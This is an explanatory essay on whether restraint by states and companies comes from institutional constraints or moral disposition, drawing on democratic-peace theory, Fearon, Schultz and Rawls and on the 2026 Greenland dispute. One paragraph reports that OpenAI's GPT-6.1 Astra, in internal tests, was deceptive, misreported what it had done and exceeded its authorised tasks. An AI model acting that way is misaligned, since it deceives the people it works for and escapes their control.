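# Institutional constraint and moral disposition as sources of restraint in states and companies

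## Why a state or company would hold back when it could act otherwise

Restraint means holding back from something one could do and would gain from. A government shows restraint when it leaves a weaker neighbour's territory alone, and a company does when it passes up a profitable risk that nobody would have stopped it from taking. Scholars have two main explanations. The institutional one is that voters, legislatures, allies or investors would penalise the act, or that it needs somebody else's consent. The moral one is that the people in charge, or the organisation they have built, think the act wrong and would refrain even if no penalty followed. Political scientists have debated the two for decades while trying to explain why democracies so rarely fight one another. The same debate now applies to companies that build advanced AI, some of which have publicly promised to hold back dangerous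 models although no authority enforces the promise.

### Greenland and GPT-6.1 Astra

In January 2026 the United States was threatening to take Greenland, an autonomous territory of Denmark, a NATO ally. On 7 January reporters from The New York Times (2026) asked President Donald Trump whether anything could stop him on the world stage, and he named one thing: "My own morality. My own mind." He would not say whether he would use the military to get the island. Two weeks later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said the US would probably get nothing without force and would be "unstoppable" with it. He then ruled it out, saying "I won't use force" (Kurtzleben, 2026).

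In September Trump settled for a security agreement that lets the US expand its military presence in Greenland but leaves the island in Danish hands (Associated Press, *After threatening to seize Greenland by force, Trump agrees to leave it*, 2026). The Danish parliament ratified it unanimously on 19 November (Jacobsen and Little, *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland, hoping to end conflict*, 2026). A week later Trump told reporters that "we got Greenland", which Danish officials called inaccurate when asked about it (Percival, *Denmark hits back at Trump over "we got Greenland" claim*, 2026).

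The company case comes from the same autumn. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had planned to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a "trade-off" and of a bar that the model had not quite met. About seven weeks later, the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The release came days before the stock-market debut of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Neither article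 mentions an order from any regulator.

### What counts as restraint, and what might cause it

Both cases look like restraint, but of the definition's two conditions, the one about gain is easy to misjudge. Trump said in Davos that the US could have taken Greenland and would have got more by doing so. But a New York Times interviewer had earlier pointed out to him that a 1951 treaty already let the US reopen old bases there and send as many troops as it liked. Trump replied that ownership was "psychologically important for me". If so, most of what he gave up was something he valued but another president might not have. OpenAI's loss is just as hard to estimate. A model that strays from its instructions and misdescribes its work is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, so part of the decision may have been ordinary quality control rather than restraint.

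Restraint can also be temporary. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing the model's tests and risks, Anthropic wrote that a large increase in capabilities had led it not to make the model generally available. Less than three months after limiting that model to a handful of organisations, the company released one of the same class to the public, with safeguards (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The delay cost Anthropic a few months of sales, much less than abandoning the product would have.

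An *institutional constraint* is a rule or arrangement that makes an act costly for a decision-maker, or puts it beyond their sole power, whatever their values. Over Greenland there was no shortage of candidates:

- Voters. In a poll published a week before the Davos speech, 71% of Americans thought taking the island by force a bad idea and 4% a good one, according to Ipsos' *Americans oppose using military force to take possession of Greenland* (2026).
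- Congress. Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill, *S. 3624* (2026), to limit the use of funds for asserting control over a NATO member's territory. It would be a mistake to make much of this one, since Semafor's *Congress starts to prepare fallbacks as Trump keeps eyeing Greenland* (2026) called it a long shot.
- Investors. Bove (2026) described stock-market jitters over a possible takeover, which the Davos speech somewhat calmed.

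A *moral disposition* is a lasting tendency to refrain from an act because one thinks it wrong, even when no penalty would follow. Trump claimed to have one in the interview. His claim is weak evidence either way, because a leader has every reason to profess scruples he lacks and may prefer to talk about interests even if he has them.

An *enforcer* is an outside authority able and willing to punish a breach. It is hard to name one for the US over Greenland, because the US made the threat and is the strongest member of the alliance. Voters, legislators and shareholders are not outside authorities, but they can still constrain a state or company by making an act very damaging to it.

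A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise to act in a way that no law requires. A company makes one when it publishes the conditions under which it will not release a model. Trump's Davos statement is close to a voluntary commitment. International law already forbids seizing another state's territory, so strictly speaking the promise added nothing to his obligations, but two weeks earlier he had said that he did not need international law. When pressed, he had also said that his administration did have to abide by it, depending on the definition.

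### The democratic peace

The outcome over Greenland fits the *democratic peace*, the well-known observation that established democracies have almost never fought wars against each other. Immanuel Kant argued in the eighteenth century that republics would bring about a similar peace. In 1964 Dean Babst examined 116 major wars between 1789 and 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments, as Stanford's Democracy Action Lab recounts in *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025). Many elected governments fought in the two world wars, but on the same side.

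The claim that democracies rarely fight each other is about pairs of countries. Researchers classify each country's government year by year, match countries into pairs (called dyads), and ask which kinds of pair end up fighting. A country can belong to many peaceful pairs and still be warlike if it fights countries outside those pairs. The claim therefore doesn't imply that democracies are peaceful towards everyone, for which the evidence is much weaker. Democracy Action Lab cites work by Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali, who found that pairs of democracies rarely went to war but that democracies did start conflicts with non-democracies. A country's type of government was not strongly related to how often it got into conflict overall.

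Researchers still disagree about how warlike democracies are towards non-democracies. The teaching text *The Democratic Peace* says they fight non-democracies "at normal rates". A 1996 article, *Assessing the dyadic nature of the democratic peace, 1918-88*, reports strong support for the claim that democracies are peaceful towards each other, but notes that much research contradicts the view that they are as prone as other states to conflict with non-democracies.

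In January 2026, Trump made his remark about his morality days after launching an operation to topple the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro (The Jakarta Post, 2026). The US used force against a ruler it did not recognise as legitimate and, within the month, ruled out force against a fellow democracy. Two cases under one leader prove nothing, but they illustrate the pattern that needs explaining.

Neither explanation, in its simplest form, fits this pattern well. Tomz and Weeks point out in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013) that if democratic leaders avoid war because voters dislike the deaths and expense, democracies should be peaceful in general, since wars against dictatorships also bring deaths and expense. A general conviction that war is wrong has the same problem, because it would protect dictatorships too.

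Each explanation therefore has a version that depends on who the other party is. On the moral side, Bruce Russett proposed that democracies extend their domestic habit of settling disputes peacefully to other democracies. On the institutional side, James Fearon argued that voters punish elected leaders for backing down, which makes those leaders' threats and promises more believable and two democracies less likely to misread each other. Both versions predict peace between democracies, and Democracy Action Lab regards it as unsettled which mechanism explains that peace.

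### A simple decision rule

Some arithmetic makes it easier to see why good conduct leaves its cause open. The rule below is this reference's own illustration and does not come from the literature. An actor keeps a promise when

c ≤ pA + m

Here c is what the actor gives up by keeping the promise, p is the chance that somebody sees a breach, and A is the penalty if they do, so pA is the expected penalty for a breach. The term m is the actor's own moral loss from breaking the promise. It isn't multiplied by p because the actor always knows what it did. The quantities c, A and m are in the same units.

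If c = 6, p = 0.5, A = 8 and m = 3, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 8 = 4. Adding the moral cost gives 7, which exceeds 6, so the actor keeps the promise. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

| Situation | c | pA | m | pA + m | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and moral cost both present | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 | kept |
| Penalty removed | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 | broken |
| Moral cost removed | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | broken |
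| Both present, higher cost | 10 | 4 | 3 | 7 | broken |

In the last row, the promise fails because the cost of keeping it has risen above the expected penalty and the moral cost combined, neither of which has fallen. For the promise to hold at c = 10, the penalty would have to rise from 8 to 14, the moral cost from 3 to 6, or the chance of detection from 50% to 87.5%.

An outsider usually sees only the last column. At c = 6, three actors keep the promise: one with an expected penalty of 7 and no scruples, one who faces no penalty but has a moral cost of 7, and the mixed actor in the table. An outsider could not tell them apart even from a long record of promises kept at c = 6.

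For the mixed actor, asking which source was the real cause is also a bad question. Between c = 4 and c = 7, the promise fails if either source is removed, so an observer who showed that the penalty mattered could not conclude that morality did not. Between 3 and 4, the penalty is enough alone but the moral cost is not. At c = 3 or below, either source is enough, and removing one has no visible effect. How much each source matters thus depends on the cost of keeping the promise as well as on the actor.

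The rule leaves out constraints that no gain can outweigh. If a leader needs a legislature's money and the legislature refuses, the leader cannot go ahead however much they would gain. Some people's scruples work the same way, and they will not consider the act whatever it offers them. The rule also treats A and m as separate, when one may contribute to the other. In John Owen's account of the democratic peace, which Democracy Action Lab summarises, citizens trust fellow liberal democracies and restrain their leaders through institutions. An institution penalises the leader, but the penalty exists because of what the citizens believe.

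### What could tell the two sources apart

One approach is to change the penalty while values stay fixed. If conduct stays the same when A or p falls to zero, something other than the penalty was sustaining it. If conduct collapses, that shows only that the penalty was necessary. With c = 6 and no penalty, the mixed actor with m = 3 breaks the promise just as the actor with no scruples does. Detecting a moderate conscience requires removing the penalty and also looking at promises with a low c. At c = 2, the mixed actor still keeps its promise and the unscrupulous one does not.

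Outside a laboratory, penalties seldom change alone. The same leader decided on Venezuela and Greenland within weeks, and the political penalty for using force was lower in Venezuela. Americans were more evenly divided over Venezuela, with 52% opposed to the military action in a CNN poll reported by The Jerusalem Post, while Ipsos found a 71 to 4 split against force in Greenland. (The two polls asked different questions, so their results are only roughly comparable.) But the potential gains also differed, and so did the moral case, since a person may sincerely think it acceptable to remove Maduro and wrong to attack Denmark. The lower penalty and the weaker moral objection both favour force in Venezuela, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

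Researchers can also hold the penalty constant and compare actors whose values differ. With an expected penalty of 4 and a cost of 6, an actor with m = 3 keeps the promise and an actor with m = 1 breaks it. This comparison is difficult because researchers must measure values independently of the conduct they are studying. If they call a company principled only because it kept its word, they cannot then use its principles to explain why it did so.

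The remaining approach is to watch what an actor does as the promise becomes more expensive to keep. The cost at which the actor gives way shows the total, pA + m, but not how much of it is the expected penalty, pA, and how much is the moral part, m. Subtracting a decent estimate of the expected penalty from the total gives m. If the expected penalty is 4, an actor who holds out until the cost reaches 7 has an m of about 3, while one who gives way as soon as the cost passes 4 has an m close to zero.

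OpenAI's two releases show how hard this is to apply. Before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its rival's stock-market debut and its own fundraising had plausibly made each further week of delay more expensive. If the new model met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed, OpenAI kept to its standard, and the release doesn't show when it would give way. If OpenAI lowered the standard as delay became more expensive, it gave way in November. To tell which happened, we would need results for both models on the same tests of scope and honesty, judged against a threshold set before either model was ready.

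## How elections, vetoes and public promises restrain leaders

Even a selfish leader may hold back because they fear losing office, need somebody else's consent, or have made a public promise that would be damaging to break. But each of these can also push a leader towards war, depending on what voters want, what the existing policy is and what the leader promised.

### Kant's devils and Madison's angels

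Immanuel Kant made the classic version of the argument in *On Perpetual Peace* (1795, translated by Ian Johnston, 2012). He argued that citizens whose consent is necessary for a war will think hard before starting one, because they will have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt afterwards. A ruler who treats the state as his property gives up none of his banquets or hunting parties and can go to war for trivial reasons. Kant also wanted states to abolish standing armies over time and to stop borrowing for foreign quarrels. Standing armies and borrowing let a government fight without asking much of its citizens at the time, which would weaken the check he relied on.

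Kant called a state with this check a republic, meaning a representative government in which the body that makes the laws does not also carry them out. He distinguished it from direct democracy, which he considered a form of despotism because the majority both makes the decisions and enforces them on anyone who disagrees.

Kant argued that even a "nation of devils" could set up a state, provided that they had reason, in reply to the many people who objected that only angels could sustain a republic. Each devil wants general laws for his own protection but would secretly like to exempt himself. The constitution must therefore make their selfish aims check one another, so that they behave in public as if they had no bad intentions. Kant thought that good morals follow from a good constitution, not the other way round.

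In the earlier decision rule, c ≤ pA + m, Kant's institutions create the penalty A immediately, while the moral cost m may develop later in people who have lived under them. If he was right, the scruples of people in an old democracy come partly from its institutions, and comparing old democracies with dictatorships will not separate the effect of institutional constraint from that of moral disposition.

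States have no government above them that can coerce them, as Kant's nation of devils does. Kant proposed a federation of free states to prevent war, but it would have no coercive power over its members, so each state's restraint abroad would still depend heavily on its domestic arrangements.

James Madison had made a related argument for the new American constitution seven years earlier, in *Federalist No. 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788. He wrote that if men were angels, they would need no government. He regarded elections as the main control on officials but not a sufficient one, so he wanted to divide power among branches whose members would have the means and personal motives to resist one another: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Madison thus relied on officials to guard their own powers, whereas Kant relied on the people who pay for a war. Madison's safeguard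 can fail when officials in different branches want the same thing, for instance because they belong to the same party and need the same voters.

### Losing office

More recent versions of Kant's argument focus on the leader's risk of losing office. *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (Schultz 1999) reviews several of them. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman, for instance, argued that war is a greater personal risk for an elected leader than for a dictator, because democratic institutions help rivals mobilise opposition and unseat a government whose policy has failed or cost too much.

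Selectorate theory gives a more exact explanation. Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith applied it to the democratic peace in 1999. The *selectorate* is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Leaders keep this support with private rewards, which only the coalition receives, and public goods, which everyone receives.

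A ruler with $100 million for private rewards could give 100 generals $1 million each, which may well keep them loyal after a lost war. The same money would give 50 million voters only $2 each. A leader with a large coalition therefore has to rely on successful policies, and a lost war is a very visible failure.

The theory therefore predicts that democratic leaders will avoid wars they do not expect to win and put more resources into those they do fight. When two democracies are in dispute, each expects the other to fight hard, so both have good reason to negotiate. A dictator is a more tempting opponent because he will put less into winning. The theory can explain peace between democracies without appealing to values, and it also fits the wars democracies fight against weaker non-democracies.

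The theory explains Greenland less well. The US was very unlikely to lose a fight with Denmark over the island, so fear of defeat can hardly have held Trump back. If voters did restrain him, it was probably because they disliked the idea itself, as the Ipsos poll suggests. In this simple form, the theory can't explain that dislike because it has no account of what voters find acceptable.

### Veto players

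George Tsebelis developed Madison's idea into a general theory in the 1990s. A *veto player* is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. The only possible changes are therefore those that every veto player prefers to the existing policy.

Suppose military spending is a point on a line from 0 to 12, currently at 5, and each player prefers whatever level is closest to their ideal.

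- A president whose ideal is 8 would accept anything between 5 and 11, because all of those levels are closer to 8 than the present one is.
- Adding a legislature whose ideal is 6 shrinks the range to between 5 and 7.
- Adding a second chamber whose ideal is 7 changes nothing. It would accept anything between 5 and 9, which includes everything that the other two can agree on.
- If the second chamber's ideal is 3 instead, it would accept only levels between 1 and 5, and no change is possible.

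Adding a veto player can never widen the range of decisions that can pass, and it narrows that range only if the new player rejects something the others would accept. A player whose preferences match an existing player's adds no constraint, so the number of bodies that must approve a decision can be a misleading measure of how constrained a leader is.

Requiring several bodies to agree before a government can break a promise adds protection only if their views can differ. Suppose three bodies must agree, and each is 60% likely to favour breaking the promise. If their views are independent, the probability that all three will favour breaking it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the promise survives 78.4% of the time. If their interests coincide completely, it survives only 40% of the time, the same as with a single body. Real cases usually lie between the two. The same calculation applies to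 company boards, whose independence from management matters more than the number of votes.

Vetoes protect existing policy, whether or not it is restrained. If a new promise needs the consent of the same three bodies, and each independently has a 60% chance of favouring it, its chance of adoption is also only 21.6%. Arrangements that make promises durable therefore make them hard to obtain.

Veto players can protect a leader's existing freedom of action, as they did with the Shaheen–Murkowski bill on Greenland. To become law, the bill needed to pass both houses of Congress and then get either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. Congress is in a much stronger position when a president needs it to approve new money, because it can stop him by doing nothing.

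### A confrontation in public

Elections and vetoes exist whether or not a leader has promised anything, but a public promise can create a further penalty for breaking it. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled how this might work in a crisis between two states.

Both states want the same thing, such as a piece of territory. Their confrontation is a *war of attrition*, a contest in which the prize goes to whoever holds out longer. At each moment, either leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses the prize and also incurs an *audience cost*, the penalty a leader's own public imposes for breaking a public commitment. This cost grows as the confrontation continues. Neither leader can observe the other's estimate of what a war would be worth.

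Suppose, purely for illustration, that a leader values giving up the prize at 0 and war at −6, and that his audience cost for backing down rises by 1 a week. After two weeks, backing down is worth −2 to him, so he would still do it if the other side refused to move. After seven weeks, backing down is worth −7 and war is still worth −6, so he would rather fight and his threat has become genuine.

The other leader learns from how long his opponent stays in the dispute. A leader who is very reluctant to fight has reason to back down early, while doing so does him little harm, so the longer he stays in, the more likely it is that he would really fight. A private assurance of resolve is much less informative, because a bluffer loses nothing by giving one.

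Which leader backs down depends on their domestic audiences. Suppose the second leader also values war at −6 but his audience cost rises by 2 a week. After three weeks he has nothing to gain from backing down, while the first leader still has three weeks in which backing down is better for him than war. Fearon found that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Publicly known differences in military strength or in interests have no direct effect once the crisis has begun, because leaders take them into account when deciding whether to enter it. A visibly weaker state that enters anyway probably has some hidden reason for confidence.

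If neither leader gives way in time, both reach the point where retreat is worse than war, and they fight. In the example, each ends up with −6, which is worse than the 0 each would have got by conceding on the first day.

Audience costs therefore bind a leader to whatever he promised, whether or not it favours peace. Slantchev's *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences* gives the Sino-Indian War of 1962 as an example. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had negotiated secretly with China over the border for years until the opposition forced him to publish the letters. After the public outcry, his government refused concessions that it might have been able to make in private. China concluded that he was committed to conceding nothing, and attacked.

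To the extent that Americans punish inconsistency, Trump's threats to take Greenland made it politically harder for him to back down, and his promise in Davos not to use force made it harder for him to use it. Public commitments can also push companies in either direction. An AI company gives itself a reason to release on time when it announces a release date, and a reason to wait when it announces a safety threshold.

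Fearon's result also rests on assumptions that may not hold. One assumption Slantchev identifies is that audience costs can grow large enough to make a leader prefer war to a concession. He doubts that leaders have much ability to create costs that large. Another is that pressing an opponent does not make conceding worse for the opponent. Public threats often do, and in a model by Shuhei Kurizaki that drops this assumption, leaders sometimes choose to make their threats privately. Fearon also suggested that elected leaders can generate larger audience costs because voters can easily remove them, but he offered this as a plausible working hypothesis and did not derive it from the model.

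### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon's later article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997), compares two ways a leader can make a promise believable. He can *tie his hands* by creating audience costs, so that he suffers later if he fails to do what he said. Or he can *sink costs* by taking on an expense now that he can't recover, for example by mobilising troops.

Suppose one leader spends 3 on a mobilisation, while another makes a speech that means he will lose 8 if he backs down. The first leader has lost his 3 whatever happens next. His spending suggests that he cares about the issue, since an indifferent leader would probably not have spent it, but it gives him no new reason to follow through. The second loses nothing unless he backs down, and the threat of that loss gives him a strong new reason to keep his word.

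Leaders can signal that they will act on a threat by tying hands, which means making public commitments that would lose them support if they backed down, or by sinking costs, which means spending money up front on steps such as mobilizing troops. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. In his model, leaders never bluff with either method, meaning they never send such a signal and then fail to respond to a challenge. He acknowledged that this was a puzzle, because real leaders do sometimes bluff.

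Part of the answer may be that the two methods are hard to separate in practice. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but also improves the chance of winning a war. That makes fighting more attractive relative to backing down, so the leader has also partly tied his hands. When a single action does both, bluffing becomes possible again.

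In the decision rule, tying hands strengthens a promise of restraint by raising A, the penalty for a breach. Money already spent does not appear in the rule, because it is gone whether or not the actor keeps the promise. A purely sunk cost can therefore *screen* actors, since only those who would have behaved well anyway are willing to pay it, but it cannot *constrain* them by changing what they do afterwards. Heavy spending on safety research may show that a company cares about safety, but the spending alone gives it no further reason to hold back a dangerous model next year. It would have such a reason if the spending had also made delay cheaper, or if customers would leave after a broken promise.

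### Why would an audience punish?

All of this assumes that the audience will impose the penalty, and it isn't obvious why it should. Schultz points out that bluffing is sometimes the best strategy, so rational voters might not mind that their leader tried it. They might even be relieved that he avoided a war.

Fearon's own answer was that voters care about national honour. He added that if voters could write a contract for their leader, they would want it to punish retreat after escalation, because the threat of punishment helps the leader bargain. But voters must still want to carry out the punishment once the crisis is over. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, objects that wanting a commitment does not make it credible. If it did, a leader could promise to resign after backing down and be believed.

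Alastair Smith proposed in 1998 that voters judge a leader's competence by whether he carries out his threats. In his model, competent leaders get better results from intervening abroad, so a leader who threatens to intervene and then does not looks incompetent. This gives voters a good reason to replace him that does not depend on honour. But in the model's main equilibrium, only competent leaders make threats and they always carry them out, so voters never see a retreat they could learn from. Slantchev objects that Smith had to assume voters would think the worst of a leader who retreated, which is what he needed to explain.

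Slantchev's alternative treats voters as employers who know less than their employee, the leader. If both wanted the same things, voters would have no reason to punish the leader even for a failed policy, because they would have chosen it themselves with the same information. They have reason to punish him when they discover that he did something they would not have wanted had they known what he knew. An audience cost is the resulting fall in his chance of staying in office.

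Voters need a credible way to learn about a leader's mistakes. In a dictatorship, the opposition is too frightened to reveal them. In a democracy, opposition politicians can say anything that might win votes, so voters learn little from their criticism. Slantchev found that politicians alone could generate audience costs only in mixed regimes, and only under fairly restrictive conditions. In democracies, a free press can inform voters even if its reporting is imperfect, provided that politicians cannot easily manipulate it. On this account, two countries with equally fair elections may differ considerably in how well their voters can hold leaders to a promise.

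Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, work out which rule for keeping or dismissing a leader would serve citizens best. Under the best rule, a leader who starts a crisis and then settles is always less likely to stay in office than one who never started it, even though the citizens in their model do not value consistency for its own sake. If a leader challenged a neighbour only when the prospects in war were good, the neighbour would respond to any challenge with a generous offer, which would tempt the leader to start crises when the prospects were poor. The lower chance of staying in office after settling removes some of that temptation.

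Whether citizens should also punish a leader for settling instead of fighting depends on how much harm war does. When war does relatively little harm, the best rule rewards settlement more than war, to offset the leader's greater willingness to fight. When war does a great deal of harm, the best rule punishes settlement relative to war. This strengthens the leader's bargaining position, and in the model it always leads to peace.

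That is a good reason for citizens to want such a rule, but it doesn't fully answer Slantchev's objection. Ashworth and Ramsay treat the citizens' rule as fixed in advance, so their citizens never have to decide after the crisis whether to follow it. The theory gives several plausible motives for punishment but doesn't guarantee that voters will act on them, so much of the question has to be studied through survey experiments and crisis histories.

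Promises of restraint raise a further complication, because voters may punish an act whether or not the leader promised to avoid it. Most Americans opposed taking Greenland by force before Trump ruled it out. The audience cost of breaking his promise would have been only the penalty beyond what he would have faced for invading without having made it. That extra penalty could have been small even if the total was large.

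### Do institutions constrain leaders or inform opponents?

An institution can reduce the number of wars by making leaders more reluctant to fight or by making their intentions easier to read. Two states that each know what the other would fight for can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war. To find out which of these effects democratic institutions have, Schultz looked at how other states respond when a democracy threatens them. Comparing how often democracies fight would not have answered the question, because both explanations are compatible with fewer wars.

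His model has up to three moves. One state decides whether to demand something under threat of force. If it does, the other concedes or resists. If the other resists, the first state either fights or backs down and incurs an audience cost, a. It fights when w, the value of war to it, is greater than −a.

Suppose that w is equally likely to be any value between −10 and 0, and that a = 4. If leaders of every type made the threat, 40% would carry it out. The table shows how institutions could change that share.

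| Effect of democratic institutions | Range of w | a | Leaders who would carry out the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 to 0 | 4 | 40% |
| War becomes politically more expensive | −12 to −2 | 4 | 20% |
| Backing down becomes more expensive | −10 to 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Both | −12 to −2 | 6 | 40% |
| Both, with a still larger audience cost | −12 to −2 | 8 | 60% |

Targets should resist a democracy's threats more often if its institutions mainly constrain its leaders, which makes the threats less believable, and less often if the institutions mainly inform other states, which makes the threats more believable. A free press or an outspoken opposition would also inform other states, as audience costs do, because a government with little support for war could not easily hide that.

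Schultz tested this on 1,654 militarised disputes between 1816 and 1980, counting a target as resisting if it threatened, displayed or used military force in response. Targets resisted democracies less often. In a typical dispute over policy between two neighbouring minor powers, the target had an estimated 43% chance of resisting a non-democracy and a 34% chance of resisting a democracy. The effect did not depend on whether the target was democratic.

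This is decent evidence for the informational view, but the effect was weaker and no longer statistically significant when Schultz included disputes that took place during the world wars. Democracies might also pick targets that are likely to give in, as one would expect if their leaders feared a costly war. When Schultz controlled for lasting differences between target countries, the estimated effect shrank by about 30%. He judged that the result still held, but he could not rule out other kinds of selection. His findings also do not show that constraints are absent. A democracy can be more reluctant to fight and still make more believable threats if its audience costs are large enough, as the last row of the table illustrates.

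A leader can avoid war without showing restraint. He shows restraint under an institutional constraint when he forgoes a profitable war because voters would punish him. But if he avoids war because the other side believes his threat and gives in, he has got what he demanded without giving anything up.

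## The claim that some peoples have a peaceful moral character

Most of the institutional theories assume that leaders look after their own interests. In *The Law of Peoples*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) argued that some societies also have a moral character, and that a world of such societies could stay at peace. He mainly asked what a just and achievable world would look like, not what caused past wars, but his answer relies on the factual claim that constitutional democracies do not go to war with one another.

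### Peoples and states

Rawls wrote about "peoples" to set them apart from states. A state, in his sense, worries constantly about its power and always pursues its own interests, which may include territory, glory, religious conversion or greater economic strength than its rivals. A liberal people has a moral nature and a reasonably just democratic government that its citizens control. Its citizens share what John Stuart Mill called "common sympathies", which make them want to live under the same government.

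Rawls used "moral nature" to mean that a people is *reasonable* as well as *rational*. A rational actor pursues its own aims effectively, while a reasonable one offers others terms they could accept as equals and keeps to them even when it could profit by breaking them. A reasonable people has a moral cost m above zero in the earlier decision rule, c ≤ pA + m. But Rawls added the condition that a people honours fair terms when it is assured that others will do the same, so its m may be much lower towards a government it does not trust.

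In *The Dilemma of Realistic Utopia*, Tan (2024) recounts Allen Buchanan's objection that Rawls's peoples are really states, because only groups with their own states could hold the powers that Rawls gives to peoples. Rawls could accept most of this, since a people in his sense does have a government. It differs from a state in what that government is willing to do.

### Why satisfied peoples have no cause for war

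Rawls thought that democracies keep the peace with one another because they have no cause to fight, not because their citizens are "peculiarly just and good". He took the idea of a *satisfied* people from the French thinker Raymond Aron, who distinguished peace by satisfaction from peace by power and peace by impotence. A satisfied people wants security, its own territory, free institutions, a decent life for its citizens and respect as an equal. One people can have all of these without another losing any.

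In the decision rule, satisfaction lowers c and moral character raises m. A satisfied people has little to gain from attacking its neighbour, so c is close to zero and the peace holds even if pA and m are also zero. Strictly speaking, this is not restraint, because the people gives nothing up. Moral character starts to matter when there is something to gain, such as oil discovered just across the border. If c rises to 6 and the expected penalty is 4, the peace holds only if m is at least 2.

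Rawls also distinguished two kinds of stability. Under a balance of power, each side refrains from attacking because it expects to lose more than it would gain. If one side then develops a weapon that reduces its expected losses below its expected gains, it has a reason to attack. Rawls called peace *stable for the right reasons* when it rests partly on each side's allegiance to fair rules, so it could survive such a change.

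Rawls thought this allegiance would develop through "moral learning". Peoples keep the rules for a time, see that others mean to keep them too, come to trust one another, and gradually accept the rules as an ideal. *Moral Psychology, Stability and The Law of Peoples* (2017) traces this reasoning to the moral psychology in his *A Theory of Justice*. The two kinds of stability look the same from outside while a balance of power lasts.

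### Commerce, growth and doctrine

In *Are Liberal Peoples Peaceful?*, Wenar and Milanovic (2008) identify three reasons Rawls had for expecting liberal peoples to be satisfied: they trade, they can do without further economic growth, and they have no official doctrine to spread. Wenar and Milanovic think all three reasons fail.

Rawls followed Montesquieu in holding that trade encourages habits such as hard work and honesty and tends to lead to peace. He added that a trading people can buy what it lacks for less than conquest would cost. Wenar and Milanovic reply that trade has also been a motive for force. Commodore Matthew Perry used the threat of the American navy to end Japan's isolation, and European powers conquered much of Africa partly to bring it under their commercial influence. The First World War began five years after Norman Angell argued in a 1909 bestseller that war between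 the European powers had become unprofitable.

Wenar and Milanovic conclude that commerce can make war more or less likely, depending on the circumstances, which seems right. Rawls's argument is strongest when two countries already trade on terms both accept. It is much weaker when one refuses to trade, as Japan did, because the other then cannot buy what it wants.

The argument about growth is the weakest. Rawls thought that a people with just institutions could stop adding to its wealth. Wenar and Milanovic know of no liberal people without the explicit aim of becoming wealthier. Even Norway and Luxembourg, which come close to meeting Rawls's social conditions, still want to be richer. His claim about growth also conflicts with the one about commerce, since people trade largely because they want to be better off.

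Rawls may not need to claim that liberal peoples are indifferent to growth, however. He allowed that peoples have economic interests and said they could meet them through negotiation and trade. He listed greater *relative* economic strength among the dangerous aims of states. If two countries' economies both grow from 100 to 120, each country is richer but their relative strength is unchanged. He could therefore drop the claim about growth and keep the more modest one that liberal peoples do not try to get ahead at others' expense.

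Even that claim is open to doubt. Rawls put no limit on inequality between peoples, and Wenar and Milanovic suggest that a liberal people near the bottom might feel its self-respect injured and turn aggressive, though they admit this is speculative.

Rawls argued that liberal peoples have no state religion and so no wish to convert others by force. Wenar and Milanovic reply that liberalism itself can give them such a wish. Americans in the tradition of President Woodrow Wilson have long believed that their country should change how others govern themselves, and US officials defended the use of force in the Middle East partly as a way to spread democracy. Rawls can't easily call this a flaw in the citizens, because he wanted them to be strongly committed to liberal values.

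Wenar and Milanovic also point out that Rawls counted citizens who would press other countries to become democratic as reasonable. This shows less than they think, because a government can apply a lot of pressure without going to war. Rawls also thought that a non-liberal society was more likely to reform if liberal peoples treated it with respect, and that contempt would only cause resentment. If he was right, anyone who wants to spread liberalism has a good reason to do it peacefully. But some liberals won't believe this, and they may well support a war.

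### What would count as evidence against Rawls?

Rawls acknowledged that democracies have often behaved badly abroad. He cited American operations against the elected governments of Salvador Allende in Chile, Jacobo Árbenz in Guatemala and Mohammad Mossadegh in Iran. He blamed these operations on failures in domestic institutions that let narrow economic interests direct the government without the public's knowledge.

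His "guiding hypothesis" was that the more fully democracies have just institutions, the more secure the peace between them, and the less likely they are to start wars with anyone else except in self-defence or to stop grave abuses of human rights. He set five conditions:

- fair equality of opportunity, especially in education
- a decent distribution of income and wealth
- work for those who can't find it, with the state as employer of last resort
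- basic health care for everyone
- public financing of elections and good public information about policy.

Wenar and Milanovic object that Rawls treats peace between imperfect democracies as evidence for his theory, but blames their imperfections when the same democracies attack someone. This reasoning could protect almost any theory from contrary evidence.

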